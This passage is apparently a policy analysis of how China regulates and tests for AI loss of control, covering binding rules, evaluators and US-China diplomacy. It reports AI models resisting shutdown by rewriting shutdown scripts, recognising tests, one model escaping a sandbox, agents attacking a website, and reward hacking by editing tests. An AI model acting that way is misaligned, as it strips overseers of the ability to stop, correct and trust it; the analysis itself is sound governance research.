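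The companion rules are also precise, unlike the texts on loss of control. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers must offer separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. If a user seems to be in danger, for example of suicide, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

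That last duty was stricter in the draft, which would have required a human to take over the conversation. A company with millions of users would have needed a large staff available at any hour. Concordia AI reports that the final version generally made compliance easier for industry while strengthening the protection of children. The change concerns distressed users rather than misaligned models, but it suggests that regulators may relax a requirement for human control when it is expensive to meet.

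The difference in speed has reasonable explanations. Companion apps already had many young users, parents could see the harm, and the remedies were familiar from earlier limits on children's gaming. Loss of control had caused no known disaster in China. A government that thinks it can manage AI's risks would probably regulate the visible one first. The difference is harder to explain if loss of control is among the leadership's most urgent concerns, because the reason to fear it is that by the time harm is visible, it may be too late to act.

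It also weakens the claim that Beijing makes binding AI rules only to police political content. The companion rules protect children and vulnerable adults, and China has issued other rules that cover more than speech. On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions finalised measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees. The committees must review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that condition.

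The ethics measures are probably the closest China has to a binding duty on loss of control, because they apply to research as well as finished products. A committee could refuse to approve a new agent until its developers had tested whether people can stop it. But institutions may run their own committees or hire outside centres to carry out the reviews, and the standards for assessing risk are still being prepared. A committee could also approve the same agent after discussing only privacy and discrimination.

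### One model, from the laboratory to the grid

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model for running agents and finds in its own tests that the model rewrites its shutdown script in 5 of 200 runs. The company can't explain why and wants to release the model next month.

The Interim Measures cover services for the public, so they don't apply while the model stays in the laboratory. The company's ethics committee has to review the project, but the engineers may not have run the shutdown tests by then, and the committee may never ask for them. If the company launches a chatbot, it must register the service and pass the security assessment, which will cover its results on the 31 content risks but probably not the five runs. The company could instead publish the weights. Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two model laws, wrote in *Science* that current rules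 exempt scientific research and the open release of models. AI Safety in China reports that the same experts favoured a "more cautious approach" for frontier models.

The company might then sell an agent built on the model to the electricity company with 40 substations. A regulator could demand testing under the May guidelines, and a good test would include trying to shut the agent down. If the regulator asked only about data security, the sale could go ahead. If the agent later broke into a contractor's website or cut off a hospital's power, the victims could sue and the police could investigate under ordinary law. But nothing in these rules clearly obliges the company to tell anyone about the five runs beforehand.

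The table lists the main instruments roughly from most to least legally binding. Those that create enforceable duties for companies are near the top, but only instruments in the lower half explicitly mention loss of control.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who must do what | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025) | Law | The state supports AI and strengthens oversight | Not mentioned |
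| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding rule | Providers of public services register and pass a security assessment | No specific duty |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Binding rule | Providers protect minors and respond to users in danger | No specific duty |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Binding measures | Companies and institutes review projects in advance | No specific duty; a committee could raise it |
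| Labelling standard (2025) | Mandatory standard | Companies mark AI-generated content | Not covered |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Binds officials | Authorities monitor AI security | Covered, if at all, under AI security in general |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Policy guidance | Regulators may require tests and recalls in sensitive sectors | Named as a security risk |
| Generative AI service standard (2025) | Voluntary, but useful for passing the assessment | Providers test for 31 risks | Not among the 31 |
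| TC260 emergency guideline (2025) | Voluntary | Providers prepare for incidents and report them | Not mentioned |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Developers and users follow its advice | Named, with countermeasures |
| AI Safety Standards System (2025) | Draft plan | TC260 writes the standards | Named, with a planned guide |
| Academy of Social Sciences model law (2026 outline) | None | Developers would assess and prevent catastrophic risks | Named, with a proposed duty |

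## Who tests Chinese models for loss of control

Chinese rules don't require developers to test for loss of control, but at least four organisations in China now run such tests: Concordia AI, the state research academy CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. There is little sign that any of them could keep a model off the market if it failed.

### DeepSeek's shutdown results

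One of the most detailed public results for a leading Chinese model comes from a test its developer paid for. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12% with them.

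A model that resists shutdown but can't copy itself to another computer is fairly easy to stop, because someone can cut the power. The result would be more worrying if a later version still resisted shutdown and could also copy itself. Even the 12% rate would be far too high for an agent that switches circuits at substations. A company that downloads the weights also has to add its own guardrails.

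Concordia AI advises caution about the exact figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test, including on the shutdown benchmark. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model that suspects a test may behave well for the testers or treat the shutdown order as part of a puzzle and work around it. The testers also saw some tendency on the model's part to look up answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although they found few actual shortcuts.

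DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. The 40% figure suggests that Concordia used this freedom. The testers had access only to the model's programming interface, so they could observe its behaviour but not examine its internals. The version number suggests a mid-August release. If so, the public learned of the shutdown results about 15 weeks after the model came out.

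DeepSeek would have had little reason to pay for this test if it cared nothing about loss of control, but its motive may have had more to do with EU regulators than with Chinese officials. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for the dangers of the most capable general models, and the EU's code of practice for those models covers nearly the same dangers as the report. The European AI Office had also chosen Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. The report is therefore better evidence that a Chinese developer will accept outside testing than that Chinese officials asked for it.

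### A risk index for the whole industry

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models over time. The first version, from 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest Risk Index for any model rose over the previous year by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures cover only the riskiest model in each area, so they don't measure how much the typical model's risk changed.

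The index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so it can rise even when the safeguards improve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index is an ability score multiplied by the share of cases in which the safeguards fail. A model with an ability score of 20 and a failure rate of 50% gets an index of 10. If its successor has an ability score of 60 and a failure rate of 40%, its index is 24. With the failure rate still at 50%, it would be 30.

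The second of these cases seems closer to what happened with loss of control in 2026. In May, AI Safety in China summarised the platform's first-quarter results as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests between versions could explain some of the rise. Still, the rise is consistent with the earlier results, and stagnating safeguards are a bad sign when agents are becoming more capable.

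Concordia's threshold has no legal effect, but it weakens one excuse for vague official documents such as TC260's first Framework, whose registration threshold has no figure. Concordia, a small organisation in Beijing, has since set its own threshold and measured models against it, so a regulator with far more resources could presumably do the same.

### CAICT's certificates

CAICT has closer ties to the government. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 with tests of harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added the frontier category, which includes deception and loss of control. It also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

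The published results do not yet cover everything on this list. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT reported on agents that run on phones and other devices. According to AI Safety in China, the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

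The testing is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes how Chinese companies register their products, CAICT tests them in June and July, and the companies receive certificates.

CAICT finds serious problems in the models it tests. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety in writing code. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But ChinAI notes that CAICT withholds the names behind most of its results, so a company choosing a model usually can't tell which ones did badly. Anonymity probably persuades more developers to take part but removes most of the commercial penalty for failing.

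A certificate for loss of control would also need to state how many trials the testers ran. A model that resists shutdown in 12% of cases has about a 28% chance of not resisting in any of ten trials. With 50 trials, the chance falls to about 0.2%. CAICT's January 2026 report describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly hard.

### The laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

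The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to linking test results to consequences. The framework it published with Concordia in July 2025 sets two kinds of limits. A model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, which covered dangers including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) continues this work and also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

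The priority reading predicted that official policy would include thresholds like these, but these red lines are the laboratory's own, and it can't impose them on anyone else. Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, sees little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models and does commercial work, so its competitors might object if it became their examiner.

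In Beijing, the institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi has built a benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, which covers agents' autonomy and existential risks. The institute used it to test more than twenty leading models and found widespread weaknesses, including in agents' autonomy. According to Triolo, Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing, while institutes in Beijing, including Tsinghua University's, work out which risks to test for and why. China therefore has more expertise than the lack of a single national testing body suggests.

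Several people told Graylin in Shanghai that American chip controls make Chinese labs more likely to cut corners on safety, because the labs have less computing power for tests. This is plausible for long tests of agents, which can be expensive, but it is a weak excuse for skipping a few hundred shutdown trials, which cost very little compared with training a leading model. Companies that want better chips also have an interest in making this argument.

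### The Association and its British counterpart

Foreign governments looking for China's equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute usually meet the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that the association mainly represents China abroad and, secondarily, advises the government. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University.

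| | China AI Safety and Development Association | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | Government body |
| Main work | Representing China abroad, advising the government | Testing models and doing research |
| Tests for loss of control | None of its own; some members run them | Runs them and publishes results |
| Money | No budget of its own in 2025 | Grew out of a task force given £100 million in 2023 |

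UK AISI and the Association differ most clearly in what they produce. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models could often manage the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it. The institute also funds a Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems that escape users' control, lie or ignore instructions. The observatory counted more than 300 in July 2026, nearly twice the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The Association's work that month included a closed-door discussion of evaluation, standards and cooperation, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety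 and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

The British institute can't block a release either, so the two bodies differ more in measurement and funding than in legal power. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the Association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, which supports reading the Association as a declaration. They also judge that many of the experts involved are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, so officials and scientists may want the same organisation for different reasons.

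### What companies have promised and published

Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT on its benchmark. They promised to set up safety teams, to test their models by attacking them as an adversary would (red-teaming), and to be more open about what the models can do. The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents.

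Few signatories have backed such promises with published evidence. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of company commitments in 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that had joined an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled it. The Seoul pledge required developers to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would stay below it.

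Concordia's July 2026 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, found that five of ten leading developers published safety results with a release. That count includes safety results of any kind, so the number that published tests for loss of control is probably lower.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. No company scored above C- for "existential safety", the weakest category across the industry. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, so its graders may be strict, but the low marks are evidence that poor preparation isn't limited to Chinese companies.

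Four of nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Not answering is poor evidence of indifference, because less than five months later DeepSeek allowed Concordia to publish the shutdown results, which revealed more than most survey answers would have.

There are other signs that companies are putting resources into safety. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by agents. A model that hacks its reward gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding agent edits the tests its program was supposed to pass. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment that developers have a commercial reason to fix, because customers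 don't want agents that cheat. Resistance to shutdown may get less attention, since it seldom makes a product worse in ordinary use.

### Kimi K3 leaves a test environment

On 6 August 2026 the American company Frontier Security announced its finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had developed the environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that the model did not try to break into other companies' websites, which makes the case milder than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

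Frontier Security's chief executive blamed missing guardrails in the model. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the fault lay in the model or in how the testers had configured the environment. If the testers had left a route to the internet open by mistake, the case would be weaker evidence about the model's willingness to break rules. It would still be a warning to operators who expect a model to stay inside a poorly sealed environment.

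Kimi K3 got out without exceptional hacking skill. Two weeks earlier, the British institute and its American counterpart had published a joint study of its cyber abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A regulator that looked only at hacking scores would have ranked Kimi K3 as much less dangerous than its rivals and might not have checked whether it stayed where its operators put it.

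Moonshot did not immediately comment on the finding. Five weeks later, a Reuters article in The Straits Times on China's preparations for loss of control cited the case as a sign that Chinese models could evade controls too, but mentioned no action by a Chinese regulator. At the end of October, AI Safety in China reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence, which looks like the company's own precaution. Regulators may have questioned Moonshot privately. But if loss of control were among their most urgent concerns, a well-publicised escape by one of the country's best models would have been a good occasion to demand a public explanation.

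Officials would have had trouble acting on the result anyway, because Moonshot had already released the model's weights. But open release makes outside testing easier, since a foreign institute can examine the model without the developer's permission.

### Ethics and reports to the government

Zhang Linghan directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview Zhang gave to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and instead depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

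This could work well if researchers trust officials and expect a sensible response. It works badly when reporting a problem hurts the developer. The engineers at the imaginary Hangzhou company, whose model rewrote its shutdown script in 5 of 200 runs, would have to report a result that might delay their release. A competitor that had never run the test would have nothing to report. Requiring every developer to test for the problem removes that disadvantage.

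Chinese standards allow developers to commission assessments from third parties, as DeepSeek did, and envisage independent bodies and security researchers auditing open models, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

A World Internet Conference report covered by AI Safety in China proposed shared evaluation tools and emergency protocols that countries could activate after identifying a catastrophic risk. The protocols would include suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. The conference has close ties to the CAC, so the regulator has probably considered the idea. The proposal is for international action, but China would not need other countries' agreement to make a rule for halting Chinese models. So far, companies have made these decisions themselves. Z.ai, for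 example, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model over a risk that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies as cybersecurity, not loss of control.

### Tests that nobody has published

Chinese agencies and companies may be testing for loss of control in secret. The CAC doesn't publish the security assessments it receives, and Zhang's account implies that warnings would go to officials, not the public. Hu Naying mentioned CAICT experiments in October 2026, for example, but didn't name the models or give scores. The lack of published results is therefore weaker evidence that loss of control is a low priority than the lack of a binding rule, since companies would have to know about a rule they must obey.

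Secrecy is a better explanation for some gaps than for others. A state laboratory has good reason to hide the details of a cyberattack that a model carried out, but much less reason to hide how often a model ignores an order to stop. An attacker would gain very little from that number, while a hospital or power company could use it to choose a safer product.

Several things could reveal unpublished work. A TC260 standard with a numerical pass mark for shutdown tests would suggest that its drafters had trial data. State bodies might advertise for specialists in testing agents or invite bids for the equipment. Zhou Bowen, the chair of TC260's safety working group, has suggested that countries recognise each other's evaluation results, which would be hard to do without sharing their methods.

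Outsiders can keep testing the open models, and the results may be the best clue to whether Chinese developers test for loss of control themselves. If DeepSeek's next model rewrote its shutdown script in 2% of cases instead of 40%, the company would very likely have measured the problem and worked on it, whether or not it published anything. Testers would need new scenarios, in case the developer had only trained the model to pass the published benchmark.

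## What happens when safety competes with growth and rivalry

A developer can run a few hundred shutdown trials at little expense. Delaying a leading model, giving up foreign sales or slowing research together with a rival would be a much bigger sacrifice, so decisions about these steps are the best evidence of what Chinese leaders would give up for safety. The clearest public occasion for such a decision came in September 2026, when the head of an American company called for a slowdown that would include China.

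### Rewards for growth

Official texts promise both development and safety, and they usually list development first. The first of Xi's four proposals in Shanghai in July 2026 was about openness and innovation, and the second was about keeping AI under control. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first task". The order of a list is weak evidence of priority, but the state's incentives also favor development. The AI Plus campaign gives officials targets for adoption, while the Frameworks give them none for safety.

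Graylin and colleagues report that superiors assess regional leaders on four results: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Suppose the party secretary of Hangzhou hears about the imaginary local company whose model rewrote its shutdown script in 5 of 200 runs. Holding the model back would hurt the first three results. It would help the fourth only if it prevented an accident, and that accident might have happened in another province or after the secretary had moved to a new post.

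The state also owns part of the industry. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and finds central and local governments seeking shares in AI start-ups. A government that owns shares in a developer gains when the developer's models sell. But ownership could also let a cautious official ask the board to postpone a release without needing a rule that allows it.

### Models held back

An official order to delay or withdraw a model because people might lose control of it would be strong evidence for the priority reading. The cases that have attracted the most attention do not provide this evidence. Z.ai itself decided to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, for cybersecurity reasons. Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights when the model left its test environment. Regulators could have given such an order privately, and a company would have little reason to publicize it.

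The costliest restriction that officials are known to have considered is on exports. According to Graylin and colleagues, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would hurt developers, because they earn little from text services at home and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

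But officials might restrict exports to keep valuable technology from competitors rather than for safety, and the same model would still run in China. Whatever the motive, a ban on publishing weights would still make a dangerous model easier to stop, because the developer would control every copy. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories didn't yet know of the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than a general move away from open weights.

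### The September proposal and the replies to it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. Amodei wanted the slowdown to be worldwide and wrote that this would require China's cooperation.

In the essay, Amodei also asked the US government to hinder Chinese developers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his demand that the United States not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. According to The News International, one of the essay's stated goals was to keep democracies' lead over autocracies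 "as large as possible".

State media made the first and harshest attacks. On 14 September, the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) covered a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial claimed that the essay was really meant to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. It also used the safety argument against Amodei, warning that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The same day, the website of People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, carried another Global Times article, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in which an expert called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless".

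A longer article four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), focused on the executives' motives. Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a public share sale. The company had also signed enormous contracts for computing power, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that stricter tests and audits would burden newcomers more than established companies. These questions about motive are fair, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits. The article also accepts that legitimate safety concerns need global discussion.

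The foreign ministry's reply was narrower than many headlines suggested. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance of AI. According to Global Times, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the reply as a response to the demand for chip restrictions. Guo called for open and inclusive development, and in the quoted remarks he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The bluntest official-sounding refusals came from a newspaper, which can speak more bluntly than a diplomat can ten days before a summit.

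Outside analysts disagreed about what the response showed. Su of Omdia stressed Beijing's resistance to American terms. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, and pointed to the new Framework's treatment of agents and self-improvement. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident. The News International adds that some analysts already regard American chip controls as a slowdown that Washington has imposed on China alone.

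### A security minister's warning about American models

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a government outlet. According to The Straits Times, Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the American models that might endanger the computer systems China most depends on, and called for much stronger AI security. In the same article, Chen listed the security of the political regime among AI's six main risks.

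Chen's warning is mainly about foreign models that can find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese networks. This is a different danger from a model escaping its operators' control, although one incident can involve both. A day later, TC260 published its account of disobedient models, which treated disobedience as a defect that any developer's model might have. Their different roles probably explain part of the contrast, since a security minister is supposed to look for foreign threats.

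The two views lead to different policies. If the danger comes from American models, a more capable Chinese model is a defence and slowing down would leave China exposed, but a stronger Chinese model adds to the risk if any sufficiently capable model might escape. The July attack on Hugging Face gave some support to both views. The agents that escaped were American, and the company used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But Kimi K3 left its own test environment a few weeks later, so it is hard to treat escape as an American problem.

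### Low priority or distrust

Chen's article also supports the strongest argument that China's response to Amodei shows safety is a low priority. If American models threaten Chinese infrastructure, slower American progress would have made China safer and given Chinese companies time to catch up. A seriously worried government could have welcomed the part of Amodei's essay about slowing down, rejected the chip controls, and proposed its own terms, such as a joint slowdown in return for access to chips. Instead, state media attacked the whole idea, and the foreign ministry talked about confrontation.

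The best case for distrust is that a slowdown would have kept China behind. If American laboratories were six months ahead and everyone agreed to halve the pace of progress, Chinese laboratories would need a year to reach the Americans' current level, and tighter chip controls could make it longer. A government could fear loss of control and still refuse an arrangement that would keep it behind a rival. The objection also predates the essay. In July, immediately after promising that AI would always be under human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

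The US government had also made Beijing no offer. On 14 September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and adding that "whoever wins AI wins". China would have been agreeing with an American company on a plan that Trump opposed.

Graylin and colleagues report that distrust also came up in conversations in Shanghai two months earlier, where Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Without prompting, several supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. These contacts did not speak for the leadership, and a shared standard would require much smaller concessions than a slowdown.

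Distrust seems the better explanation of the refusal, because almost any Chinese government would have refused those terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightened government would refuse them 85% of the time and an unconcerned one 98% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the fear is real only from 50% to about 46%. A Chinese counteroffer that included some restraint on Chinese laboratories would have been much stronger evidence of fear, since an unconcerned government would have had little reason to make one.

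### Who the documents are for

If the safety language exists mainly to impress foreigners, Beijing could ignore it whenever it conflicts with growth or competition with rivals. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which introduced the phrase about human control, is the clearest example of a text written for foreigners. China has promoted it in international meetings ever since.

The diplomacy that followed had little to do with control. In the Shanghai speech, Xi said that since proposing the Initiative, China had sponsored a United Nations resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire skills and infrastructure. It had also published an action plan on the same subject, announced a programme of international cooperation on using AI, and called for a new AI organisation. None of the titles on this list refers to stopping or testing a dangerous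 model.

The Initiative had more effect on safety work inside China, because it led to TC260's first Framework. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 describes the first version as a way to promote consensus "among governments", but they judge version 2.0, which came out at a domestic event, to be mainly for Chinese readers. In their view, it offered other countries an example to follow but laid no groundwork for a specific agreement.

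Framework 3.0 is harder to interpret. TC260 released it ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington, which fits Thorbecke's view that it was aimed at Western readers. But the committee was probably keeping to its yearly schedule, since all three versions came out on a Monday between 9 and 15 September.

The contents suggest that different parts are meant for different readers. An engineer at a Chinese company might need the nine pages on managing agents' permissions, tools and memory, but a diplomat has little use for them. The clause about consensus norms for catastrophic risks is more useful to a foreign ministry. An English edition costs little to produce and could also reassure the foreign customers that Chinese developers increasingly depend on.

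Addressing foreigners isn't evidence of insincerity. A government that feared an escaped foreign model couldn't regulate foreign companies, so it would have to persuade their governments to take precautions. The domestic release suggests that TC260 expects someone in China to use the document. It is weaker evidence that China's leaders would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

### An organisation for sharing AI

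China's largest diplomatic effort on AI in 2026 was the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Cuba among the reported members, and no major Western democracy joined. The organisation is based in Shanghai and focuses on training, infrastructure and access to AI for developing countries. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and an AI-based weather-warning system for 30 countries.

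This agenda fits what many governments want. At a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva that month, most of the non-government groups that submitted comments ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity-building. China's founding of a body to spread AI therefore does not necessarily show that it was avoiding the subject of safety, but it adds to the evidence that Beijing puts more diplomatic effort into promoting wider use of AI than into limiting it.

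Graylin sets out two interpretations of the organisation. The competitive interpretation is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. The complementary interpretation is that the organisation would do much the same work as a fund the United Nations has proposed, and that the two could be combined. Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions, while the complementary one is right about the organisation's actual work.

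Under either interpretation, the organisation is not a good place to deal with loss of control. The United States, whose companies build the strongest models, is not a member, and most of the reported members have no developer near the frontier. The organisation could still help by teaching regulators in those countries to test the Chinese models they import. For example, a hospital in Jakarta that wants to use DeepSeek's model would benefit from knowing how often the model resists shutdown.

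### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China had one concrete understanding on AI before 2026. In Lima in 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not issued its own statement when Asia Society described the plan. Further meetings followed in the autumn.

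| Meeting in 2026 | Main reported result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A plan for government talks on AI |
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | An understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI |

Chinese and US officials held talks on AI shortly before the Washington summit, alongside their trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then published nearly identical descriptions of the result that differed in one term. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses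 "AI" in both places. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about systems more intelligent than humans.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit, but analysts it cites thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Two days later, Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China agreed to discuss AI incidents with Washington less than two weeks after its state media denounced Amodei, which is evidence that it does not refuse to discuss the subject altogether.

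Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, described a more ambitious agenda in November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange could reveal whether Chinese officials have a method for testing for loss of control.

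In Shenzhen, Xi again asked China and the United States to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would accept joint rules, because Washington was likely to refuse them and China would then not have to follow them. For the same reason, American calls for a slowdown that Beijing is sure to reject are weak evidence that the United States would slow down.

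AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the military understanding comes from Bessent's account in a television interview the next day. It covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak standard, since an officer who approves a list of 50 targets in two minutes meets it. The understanding also concerns armed forces, so it places no duty on a company whose agent ignores a shutdown command.

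BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement in Shenzhen, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and its report deserves little weight unless one of the governments confirms it. It also reports that Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new limits as a strain on the improved relationship, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to hold another summit in Miami in December, where they may return to the subject.

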